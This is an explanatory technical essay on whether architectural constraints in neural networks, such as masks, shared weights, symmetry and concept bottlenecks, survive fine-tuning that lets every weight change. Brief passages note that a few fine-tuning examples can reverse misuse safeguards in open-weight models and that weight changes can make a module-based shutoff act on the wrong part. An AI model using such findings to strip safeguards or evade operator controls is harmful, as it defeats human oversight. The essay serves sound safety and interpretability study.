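# Do Architectural Constraints Survive Unconstrained Fine-Tuning?

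## What does it mean for a constraint to survive fine-tuning?

An architectural constraint is a restriction that designers put on a neural network to make it compute in a particular way. They might delete most of its connections, make distant parts of it use the same numbers, or split it into modules with different jobs. A well-chosen constraint saves data and computing power, and some designers also hope to use constraints for safety, for instance by keeping a dangerous ability in a part of the network that they can switch off. But other people usually train the network further on other data, often letting every number in it change. Whether the constraint survives this training depends on what "constraint" means, because the word covers several things, and one can survive without the others.

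### Training and retraining

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, joined by connections that each have a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. A loss function turns the mistakes into a number, such as half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. In gradient descent, a program computes the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as each weight increases, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Using the whole dataset for every step takes a lot of computation, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch.

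Developers train large models in stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on huge and varied data and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on something narrower, such as a large set of radiological images, an example the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives. Some fine-tuning methods freeze most of the weights. Unconstrained fine-tuning lets every weight change, and no term in the loss protects whatever property the network had before. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download and cannot recall them.

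### Symmetry

Much of the exact mathematics on this subject concerns symmetry. A square photograph still fits its frame when turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These four turns form a group because one turn followed by another is again one of the four, each turn can be undone by one of the four, and the turn by 0 degrees does nothing. The formal definition also requires that bracketing make no difference when three transformations are combined. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) illustrates the definition with the three rotations and three reflections of a regular triangle. The four turned copies of a single picture make up its orbit.

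A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input does not change the output, so that f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x. It is equivariant if the output transforms to match, so that f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. Invariance is the special case in which the group leaves outputs unchanged. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard examples. A program that decides whether a picture contains a cat should be invariant to shifts, because the answer does not depend on where the cat is. A program that marks the cat's pixels should be equivariant to shifts, because the marks should move with the cat.

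Designers can build such a symmetry into the network, or they can use data augmentation, training the network on transformed copies of the data in the hope that it learns the symmetry.

### Three places where a property can live

Sometimes the property is built into the computation itself, which makes it a hard constraint. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the textbook case, the convolutional network used for images. A fully connected network, in which every neuron reads every value in the previous layer, becomes convolutional when we remove the connections that reach beyond a small patch of the image and force the remaining weights to be the same at every position. The program stores one small filter and applies it everywhere, so training can change the filter but cannot make it differ between the left and right of the picture.

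The same pattern can also be present in the weights without anything enforcing it. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) rewrote a convolutional network as a fully connected one, with zeros where the convolutional network had no connection and repeated copies where it had one shared filter. The two networks compute exactly the same function, but in the fully connected one every zero and every copy is an ordinary weight that the next training step may alter. Changing how the weights are stored was enough to turn a hard constraint into initial structure.

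Much of what people credit to architecture can come from a network's initial weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared four common architectures using meta-learning, which trains the starting weights (and here the learning rates too) so that a network picks up new tasks quickly. In one task, the networks had to learn a concept from five examples shown as images. Starting from random weights, a plain fully connected network reached 63.5% accuracy after 200 training steps, and a convolutional network reached 71.7%. After meta-learning, they reached 82.3% and 84.2% in a single step. Meta-learning removed most of the gap between the architectures, but every architecture still did badly on problems far from those it had meta-trained on.

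Finally, the constraint may be a behaviour that the network learned because a training objective rewarded it. Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests this way, and ordinary networks trained with data augmentation learn to recognise rotated objects this way. Nothing in the program enforces the behaviour, and there may be no tidy pattern in the weights that corresponds to it.

Researchers use "architectural" loosely for hard constraints, initial structure and learned behaviour. For example, d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the "persistence of the architectural bias" in networks after removing the architectural constraint. The bias that persisted was a pattern in the weights. This usage is harmless in context, but it can lead readers to assume wrongly that initial structure or learned behaviour will be as sturdy as a hard constraint, which cannot break during training. A hard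 constraint holds as long as people keep using the same program, but whether it still does its job is an open question. Whether initial structure survives depends on the gradients, and whether learned behaviour survives depends on which behaviour the new data reinforce.

The constraint also does not guarantee the behaviour. Wilson cites the finding that vision transformers, which lack the built-in shift symmetry of convolutional networks, can be more equivariant to shifts than those networks after training. The reason is aliasing. When a network shrinks an image by keeping only some of its values, a small shift changes which values it keeps, and this breaks the built-in symmetry.

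### Two weights

A model with two weights can show the difference between enforced and unenforced structure. The model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts at w = (1, 1). Because the weights are equal, the output is invariant to swapping the two inputs. The loss is (f − y)²/2, where y is the target, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the error, f − y, times that weight's input.

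Now suppose we fine-tune on a single example, x = (1, 0) with target y = 0. The output is 1, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). One step takes the weights to (0.9, 1). The weights are no longer equal because the example used only the first one.

If we add the mirrored example, x = (0, 1) with the same target, the average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), and the step leads to (0.95, 0.95). The weights are still equal, although nothing in the program forces them to be. They stay equal because they started equal and the symmetric data give them equal gradients.

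Finally, let the program store one number v and use it for both weights, so that f = v(x₁ + x₂). Training on the first example alone now moves v from 1 to 0.9, so the weights become (0.9, 0.9). They would stay equal with any other data too. This is the hard constraint, and it prevents the model from ever learning to treat the inputs differently, even where it should.

For an example of the middle case, suppose training uses minibatches of one, drawing one of the two mirrored examples at random at each step. The first step then moves the weights to (0.9, 1) or (1, 0.9). The two weights are equal when averaged over many runs, but they differ in any single run. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) analyzes the general case for deep networks, comparing free weights trained on augmented data with weights that must stay equivariant.

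A model's computation can also be symmetric when its weights are not. *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) distinguishes equivariant architectures, whose weights the group leaves unchanged, from feature averaging, which runs the network on all the transformed copies of an input and averages the results. With the lopsided weights (0.9, 1), the model returns 0.9 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1); feature averaging returns 0.95 for both.

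### Measuring what is left

For a pattern in the weights, the natural measure is distance. The weight settings that satisfy a linear constraint exactly (here, all those with w₁ = w₂) form its constraint subspace. Let P be the projection that replaces any w by the nearest point in that subspace. The relative distance is

‖w − Pw‖ / ‖w‖,

where the bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a symmetry, as Nordenfors and colleagues explain, projecting amounts to averaging the transformed versions of the weights over the whole group. In the example, that means averaging (0.9, 1) with its swapped version (1, 0.9), which gives (0.95, 0.95), and the relative distance comes to about 5.3%. If the constraint demands zeros, P just sets the forbidden weights to zero. d'Ascoli and colleagues use this version, dividing the length of the weights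 outside the small patches by the length of all the weights. Their ratio tracks only half of the convolutional constraint, though. It would read zero for a network in which every copy of a filter had drifted off on its own, and they look at weight sharing separately.

One can also measure survival by counting weights. For a sparse network, the obvious measure is the share of weights that are exactly zero. For shared weights, *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) divides the number of distinct non-zero weights by the number of all non-zero weights. Exact counts can change sharply when the weights barely move. In the two-weight model, a single step on a single example raises that fraction from 1/2 to 1, so the sharing has vanished completely by this count, but the weights are only 5% away from it by distance. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only one of them can make the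 same training run look like collapse or like near-perfect persistence.

For the function, survival can be measured by equivariance error, which is the difference between the output for a transformed input and the correspondingly transformed output for the original input. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) rotate the input in every direction, rotate each output back, and measure the spread of the results, which is zero only if the function is exactly equivariant. They applied this to a model of atoms and molecules that had learned rotational symmetry from augmented data, and found that the learned symmetry was good but clearly approximate. For the typical structure, the equivariance error was 10% of the model's total error for energies and 31% for forces that the network predicted directly.

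Raw equivariance error can be misleading because it grows with the size of the outputs. On the input (1, 0), the weights (0.9, 1) give an error of 0.1, and doubling both weights doubles the error, though the model is no less symmetric. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, therefore divide the error by the size of the input and by the function's local sensitivity to its inputs, which gives about 0.074 for both sets of weights. A more difficult problem is that a function can be trivially symmetric, since one that always outputs zero is perfectly invariant. Domina and colleagues found that for one of their targets the equivariance error rose during training, because the untrained model's outputs were close to zero. A low error after fine-tuning is therefore little evidence that a constraint has survived unless the network also still performs its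 task.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) proves that the squared-error loss over transformed data is the sum of the error of the averaged prediction and the variance of the predictions around that average. The variance is exactly the loss due to broken symmetry. The two-weight model at (0.9, 1) gives outputs of 0.9 and 1 where the target is 0, so its mean squared error is 0.905. The average prediction, 0.95, accounts for 0.9025 of that and the asymmetry for 0.0025, under 0.3% of the total. A small asymmetry adds so little to the loss that training on the task gives only a weak signal for correcting it.

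All this assumes that we know how the group should act on the outputs. For hidden layers we often do not, because a layer may encode a rotation in an unfamiliar way. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much information a layer's response to an input gives about its response to the transformed input, without specifying the map between them.

A learned behaviour that isn't defined by a symmetry group needs a simpler measure, such as the change in the share of harmful requests that a language model refuses before and after fine-tuning. Such test scores can change quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resistant to misuse. The scores also cover only the requests that somebody thought to test.

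### Why weights and behaviour come apart

In the two-weight model, measuring the weights is nearly enough to infer the output's asymmetry, which equals the difference between the weights times the difference between the inputs. In larger networks, neither a large nor a small difference between the weights reliably indicates how asymmetric the output is.

Many small weight changes can add up to a large change in a neuron's output. A neuron with 10,000 inputs might use only one of them, with a weight of 1 and zeros everywhere else. If fine-tuning raises each zero to 0.001, the relative distance from the old pattern is only about 10%, but when all the inputs equal 1, the output goes from 1 to about 11. A milder version of this effect appeared in the networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues. The weights outside the patches never made up more than 8% of the weight vector's total length, against about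 97% in an ordinary fully connected network, and they were useless on their own. Combined with the weights inside the patches, they could still improve accuracy a great deal if the researchers had lifted the constraint early enough.

The opposite failure comes from weight-space symmetry, the fact that different weights can give the same function. Zhao and colleagues catalogue the common cases. In a network whose neurons pass on positive values and block negative ones, multiplying all the weights going into a neuron by ten and dividing those coming out by ten leaves every output unchanged. So does swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections. Suppose the constraint was that neuron A reads only the left half of an image and neuron B only the right half. After a swap, each neuron's incoming weights are where the constraint required zeros. The relative distance for that layer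 is then 100%, the largest value possible, even though the network computes the same function as before.

Whether that swap counts as losing the constraint depends on the constraint's purpose. If the purpose was to make the network process the two halves separately, it still does. If the purpose was to let an operator block the left half by switching off neuron A, doing so will now block the right half instead.

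## If the constraint stays built into the network, can training still defeat its purpose?

Training cannot break a hard constraint, as the algebra shows for masks, shared weights, and bottlenecks. A mask is a fixed list of zeros and ones that multiplies the stored weights before the network uses them. If v is a stored weight and m is its mask entry, the network uses w = mv. Where m is 0, w is 0 for any v, and the gradient for v is also 0 because changing v changes nothing. Shared weights work as in the two-weight model, except that v is now a list of stored numbers, which a fixed matrix B of zeros and ones copies into place, so that w = Bv. A training step that adds Δv to the list adds BΔv to the weights, so the copies stay identical. A bottleneck is a narrow layer that all information must pass through. The output is h(g(x)), where g maps the input x to the narrow layer's values and h maps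 those values to a prediction. Two inputs with the same g(x) therefore get the same prediction, whatever weights training gives g and h.

These guarantees hold for any data and any loss, but the mask and the matrix B are only code, which anyone with the weights can replace. If they remove the mask, the masked weights affect the output again, and training can change them.

But designers usually impose zeroed or shared weights to get some other property, such as a network that treats an object the same way wherever it appears, or one whose reasoning people can read. The constraint guarantees neither, just as a mask can keep two modules separate without making them learn different functions. Gradient descent lowers the loss in whatever way the architecture allows, including ways that designers can easily overlook.

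### How convolutional networks learn where things are

Many modern convolutional networks apply their shared filters and then use global pooling, which keeps only the average or maximum of each filter's responses over the whole image. The output can still depend on where in the image an object is, even though pooling seems to discard position, because of how these networks handle the image's edges. A filter centred on an edge pixel needs values from outside the image, and most networks supply zeros, which is called zero padding.

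In an image that is a single row of pixels, a filter with weights (0, 0, 1) gives a response at each position equal to the value of the pixel to its right. If the only bright pixel is at the right end, the response is 1 at the position before it. If the only bright pixel is at the left end, there is no position to its left, so all the responses are 0. The network then takes the maximum response, which is 1 for the right end and 0 for the left end, so it can distinguish the two locations with a single filter whose weights are the same everywhere.

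Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, got the same result with real training. A network with one 5×5 filter and global max pooling learned to distinguish perfectly between an identical patch in the top left and the bottom right of an image. The effect reaches further from the edge in deeper networks, because each layer passes edge information inwards. ResNet-18, a common network, could still distinguish the two corners with an empty border of 128 pixels around them. That is further than any pixel lies from an edge in the usual 224-pixel photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Filters trained on ImageNet and then frozen revealed position further from the edge than frozen random filters did, so ordinary training had made the leak worse.

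Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained only to classify photographs also encode position. They froze each network and trained one small layer to turn its internal values into a map that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the photograph showed. The rank correlation between the predicted and true maps was 0.01 when the layer was given the photograph directly, 0.74 when it was given VGG16's internal values and 0.93 when it was given ResNet-152's. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation to 0.38.

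A convolutional network's ability to detect position matters when position predicts the label in the training data. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left always appeared near the top, and pairs with red on the right near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images that kept these positions and 8.4% on images that swapped them. The network had mostly learned to tell top from bottom, which perfect weight sharing was supposed to prevent.

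Without any padding the result was even worse, 100% and 0.2%. This seems to contradict *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which reports that networks cannot encode position without padding. The two tests probably measure different things. Without padding, each response depends only on the patch of image beneath the filter, so a blank image gives equal responses everywhere, and a position map cannot be derived from them. But parts of the filter still never reach an object at the edge, and a classifier can exploit that.

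To fix this, Kayhan and van Gemert recommend padding so widely that every part of the filter passes over every pixel. With this padding, accuracy on the colour task was 89.7% on both test sets. Training a 50-layer network took only about 15% longer, and with just 50 ImageNet images per class, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.1%. But position information can help in some tasks. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 to label every pixel of a scene, removing the padding cut its score from 23.1% to 12.3%.

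### Shifts and aliasing

Convolutional networks lose exact equivariance through aliasing as well as at image borders. Aliasing occurs when a pattern too fine for the sampling grid appears as a coarser one that wasn't in the original. In an extreme case, keeping every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, but shifting the row by one place first gives 0, 0, 0. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) work out the effect for waves in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. On a grid of 8 points, a wave with 6 cycles is indistinguishable from one with 2 cycles running the other way. Shifting the sampled picture therefore moves the 6-cycle wave a third as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

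Pointwise nonlinearities, the functions that a network applies to each value separately, also cause aliasing. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, since sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2, and replacing its negative values with zero adds a series of higher frequencies. These higher frequencies alias if the grid is too coarse to represent them. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel reveal this problem, but whole-pixel shifts do not, because a function applied to each pixel separately gives the same values in their new places.

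The Lie derivative measures how fast a function starts to violate a symmetry. Let T_t shift or rotate an input by a small amount t. Then

Lf(x) = d/dt [T_t⁻¹ f(T_t x)] at t = 0.

The Lie derivative measures how fast a network's output changes when we transform the input slightly and then undo the transformation on the output. If the output should be invariant, there is nothing to undo. For example, let f = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² and rotate the point (x₁, x₂). The Lie derivative is 2(w₂ − w₁)x₁x₂, which is zero for every input exactly when the weights are equal. With weights (0.9, 1) and input (1, 1), it is 0.2. Gruver and colleagues square the length of this derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over images to get the local equivariance error. A chain rule splits the derivative into one term per layer, each multiplied by how much the later layers amplify or damp it, so the method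 also shows which layers break the equivariance.

"The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" measured equivariance error in 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower error, and among models of similar accuracy there was no significant difference between convolutional networks and architectures without built-in shift symmetry, such as vision transformers. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. Blurring before downsampling reduced the error in a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training recipes could reduce it more.

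Other people had trained these models in many different ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the convolutional constraint. It does show that the constraint was not decisive in practice. On medical images, the error grew by comparable amounts for convolutional networks and transformers, although the constraint might be expected to matter more on unfamiliar images, where learned symmetry is not guaranteed to hold.

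The results are less one-sided when the symmetry is built in more carefully. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated to every angle, reaching a test error of 1.14%. An early network with built-in rotation symmetry had an error of 2.28%, but the best such network had 0.68%.

Ordinary convolutional networks were never fully equivariant, so a defender of architectural constraints can fairly blame their failures on an incomplete design rather than on hard constraints. Later work supports this reply but also finds a tradeoff. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) rebuilds a vision transformer so that nearly every step is equivariant to shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel. The model filters out frequencies that the next grid cannot represent, and it computes each nonlinearity on a finer grid before filtering and downsampling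 the result. The paper compares this model with the original and with adaptive sampling, which selects pixels so that the selection moves with the image under whole-pixel shifts.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Same answer after whole-pixel shift | Same answer after half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
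| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free model lost almost no accuracy but took about seven times as long to train, mainly because the filtering runs slowly on current hardware. Its equivariance is still not exact. Replacing the nonlinearities with polynomials would make them exactly equivariant, because a polynomial raises frequencies only by a known multiple and the designer can leave room for the higher frequencies. When Michaeli and Soudry tried this, accuracy fell significantly, so they kept the usual function and accepted the small remaining error. The exact guarantee would also cover only idealised shifts, in which whatever leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other. The alias-free model was still the most robust of those they tested under more realistic shifts, but no theorem covers those shifts.

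### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model must make its predictions from concepts that people have named. To identify a bird, it might first estimate whether the bird has black wings and is medium-sized, then predict the species from those estimates alone. An expert can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and run the prediction again. Usually each concept is a "soft" value, a probability between 0 and 1, which creates a problem because a probability can carry much more information than a yes or no.

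Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a model using only those answers could get at most 50% accuracy. Theirs got 69%. They had trained the concept part first, without odd and even labels, so nothing had pushed it to encode the answer. But the concept part outputs probabilities, which reflect how far each image lies from the boundary of "4" or "5". An image of a 9 might get a slightly higher "4" score than an image of a 0, for example, and the second part of the model can learn to use such differences.

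Training both parts together increases leakage. In another experiment, the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had slots for only two of them. A model given only the signs of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half.) The bottleneck model reached 0.999, and each of its two slots carried information about the missing quantity. Adding an unlabeled slot did not keep the named ones free of leakage.

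*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives leakage an exact definition,

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the soft ones. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so leakage is how much the soft values reduce uncertainty about the label once we know the yes-or-no values. Accuracy alone will not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

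Low leakage scores can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information a predicted concept carries about the label in four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a version that represents each concept with a longer list of numbers scored 0.098. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

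A cleverer test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, which makes them meaningless, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a model with "hard" concepts, rounded to 0 or 1, stayed at or near chance. A "label-free" model, a type that usually gets its concepts from another AI model instead of human annotators, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with the true ones. Correcting every concept to its true value sharply lowered the label-free model's accuracy, so its bottleneck had lost its practical purpose.

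Rounding concept values to yes or no is therefore the obvious repair, but it works only when there are few concepts. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 kinds of input, whatever the concepts are called, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one would expect. The problem is worse with soft, unrounded values. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear rule can separate the classes using the d numbers that describe an image internally, then on the order of d random concepts will very probably preserve that separation. This makes sense because d independent weighted sums are enough to recover d numbers. The paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree of m smaller ones with their own concepts, which multiplies the number of random concepts needed by m. Limiting how many concepts contribute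 to each decision also helps, but *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that models trained on random words still do much better than chance. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that with enough leakage, the bottleneck becomes much like any other layer.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage does not need to be eliminated, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model can hardly recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales", and on a standard set of bird photographs, the models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing some leakage but training the model to predict well also when someone sets all the concepts to their true values. This is convincing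 if the bottleneck is meant to let experts correct the model, but less so if it is meant to explain the model's predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with missing concepts even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions, but this seems too strong. A model with a few hard concepts may predict badly, yet those concepts determine every prediction it makes. In the example with three quantities, ensuring this lowers the AUC from 0.999 to 0.875.

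The program fixes how many values pass through the bottleneck, but their meanings come from a training objective that rewards matching the concept labels. Unconstrained fine-tuning by definition drops that objective. The prediction will still pass through the slot named "black wings" afterwards, but nothing requires that slot to represent wing color.

### A normalisation layer that undid the constraint

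In the language models that researchers try to reverse-engineer, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads features over combinations of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the nonlinearity. Their function, SoLU, is

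SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking most of the total. A feature that sits on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers then followed SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and rescales the result to a standard size. This restored almost all of the lost performance. In blinded tests on models of up to 40 layers, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, against 35% in ordinary models. With 64 layers the difference was smaller, at 42% against 33%.

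SoLU still penalises spread-out features by shrinking them, but the normalisation that follows also reverses this shrinking. SoLU turns the spread-out list (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and normalisation turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1), which has the same length as the normalised version of (4, 0, 0, 0). This happens because the softmax denominator scales the whole list by one number, and normalisation cancels any such scaling.

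Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models used this. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. This is weak evidence by itself, because it was an informal check on a single neuron and the researcher knew which examples were which. The recovery in performance fits the same explanation, though it could also have come partly from easier optimisation. Removing the normalisation would close this route, but it would also bring back the 30–50% loss in effective size.

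The researchers later became more pessimistic about the interpretability scores too. Evaluators had seen only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. Further experiments suggested that a neuron can look specific in those examples without being specific in general, especially when designers optimise for looking specific there. In later work, the researchers examined the full range of activations and separated features after training, instead of relying on the architecture to give each feature its own neuron.

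## Which weight structures does gradient training preserve whatever the data?

When nothing enforces a pattern, its survival usually depends on the data, as it did for the equal weights in the two-weight model. But if a network starts with certain patterns, gradient descent preserves them on every dataset, even though every weight is free to change. These patterns come from weight-space symmetries, such as swapping two hidden neurons. Preservation on every dataset matters because designers rarely know what data other people will use for fine-tuning.

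### Why a reflection keeps the gradient in its plane

Let w be the network's weights and ℓ(w) its loss on one example. Let n be a unit vector perpendicular to a plane through the origin of weight space. Reflecting w in the plane gives w − 2(n·w)n, which reverses the component of w along n and leaves the rest unchanged. With two weights, the plane is a line, and reflecting in the line w₁ = w₂ swaps the weights.

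Suppose this reflection never changes the loss. If w lies on the plane, then w + sn and w − sn are mirror images, so they have the same loss for every distance s. The loss along this line is therefore symmetric about s = 0, so its slope there is zero. That slope is n·∇ℓ(w), the component of the gradient that points off the plane. The gradient therefore lies in the plane, and a training step that starts on the plane also ends on it.

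The argument applies to each example separately, so it holds for any minibatch and step size. It doesn't apply to the two-weight model, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Swapping unequal weights changes that output whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, so the loss on a single example is not symmetric.

Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves a more general theorem, in which the reflection may reverse several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix O are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the reflection takes w to w − 2OOᵀw, and the mirror is the set of points with Oᵀw = 0. The theorem also allows for weight decay, a penalty γ‖w‖² that training adds to the loss to keep the weights small. If the reflection leaves the loss without this penalty unchanged, then:

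1. At every point on the mirror, the gradient has no component pointing off the mirror, whatever the value of γ.
2. At such a point, the Hessian (the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves) splits into one block for directions along the mirror and another for directions off it.
3. For any point off the mirror, enough weight decay makes the nearest point on the mirror a better solution.
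4. With enough weight decay, every minimum lies on the mirror.

The gradient result is what preserves a pattern during fine-tuning. Because the Hessian splits, a small displacement off the mirror grows or shrinks almost independently of movement along it, so it is possible to work out when training returns to the mirror.

Weight decay favours the mirror because moving a point there from a distance s reduces ‖w‖² by s². If the move raises the unpenalised loss by 0.02 and s = 0.5, the mirror has the lower total loss whenever γ exceeds 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. Showing that every minimum lies on the mirror requires much stronger assumptions. Ziyin assumes a lower limit on the loss's curvature and takes γ large enough to make the whole loss convex (bowl-shaped), with a single minimum. The mirror image of that minimum would also be a minimum, so the minimum must lie on the mirror. With ordinary weight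 decay, a network's loss is far from convex, so this result has little bearing on practice.

Different symmetries preserve different structures. In a transformer's attention layers, for example, the output depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so rotating one matrix leaves the output unchanged if the other is rotated to compensate. The mirrors of this symmetry contain low-rank matrices, which have fewer independent directions than their size allows. When Ziyin trained a one-layer transformer with stronger weight decay, the ranks of the two matrices fell together.

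### Identical neurons and dead neurons

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study invariant sets, which they define as sets of weight settings that SGD never leaves for any learning rate, batch size or choice of minibatches. They concentrate on two that occur in almost every network. We can check both by hand in a two-layer network,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …,

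where neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and σ is the activation function, the nonlinearity that each neuron applies. With the loss (f − y)²/2 and error e = f − y, the gradients for neuron i are

- for aᵢ: e σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)
- for wᵢ: e aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) x
- for bᵢ: e aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

In these formulas, each neuron's gradients depend only on the input x and error e, which all neurons share, and on the neuron's own weights and bias. Two neurons with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore get the same gradients and stay identical. For example, suppose both have w = 1 and a = 0.5, with no biases and an activation that passes positive values unchanged. If x = 2 and y = 1, the output is 2 and the error is 1. Each neuron's gradient is 2 for a and 1 for w, so a step of size 0.1 changes both neurons to a = 0.3 and w = 0.9.

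Equal incoming weights can become unequal if the outgoing weights differ. If the outgoing weights are 0.5 and 0.1 and the target is 0.2, the error is again 1, but the incoming weights now have gradients of 1 and 0.2. One step takes them to 0.9 and 0.98.

The other case is a dead neuron, whose weights and bias are all zero. The gradients for its incoming weights and bias contain the outgoing weight aᵢ as a factor, so they are zero. The gradient for aᵢ is e σ(0), which is also zero if the activation function passes through the origin. Most popular ones do, including tanh, ReLU and GELU, so the neuron stays dead on any data. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so the outgoing weight moves in the first step and the incoming weights move in the second.

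The weights on both sides of the neuron must be zero for this to work. If an engineer zeroes only the outgoing weight, that weight still has a gradient of e σ(w·x + b), so training can reconnect the neuron at once. People also call a ReLU neuron dead if its input is negative for all the training data. New data can revive such a neuron, but not one whose weights and bias are all zero.

Swapping two neurons is an exact reflection in weight space. So is reversing the signs of all of one neuron's weights if σ is odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)), as tanh is. ReLU isn't odd, but Chen and colleagues prove that an approximate symmetry close to the set is enough. A network has many of these sets, since a hidden layer of 100 neurons contains 100 possible dead neurons and 4,950 possible identical pairs. Residual connections, which add one layer's values directly to a later layer's, make the conditions stricter because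 the neurons they link must satisfy them too.

Within these sets, training preserves a pattern in the weights but not a behaviour. A network with one dead neuron, or with two identical ones, computes the same function as some network with one fewer neuron. Fine-tuning can still teach it anything the smaller network could learn.

### Which training methods preserve the pattern

L2 weight decay, the penalty described above, pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so it keeps equal weights equal and zeros at zero. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves that any update rule that treats neurons interchangeably gives identical neurons identical updates. Such rules include SGD and Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients.

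With Adam, two identical neurons stay identical only if their running averages also start equal. A new fine-tuning run normally satisfies this because all the averages start at zero. But if someone copies a neuron partway through training and resets the averages only for the copy, the two neurons' weights will diverge.

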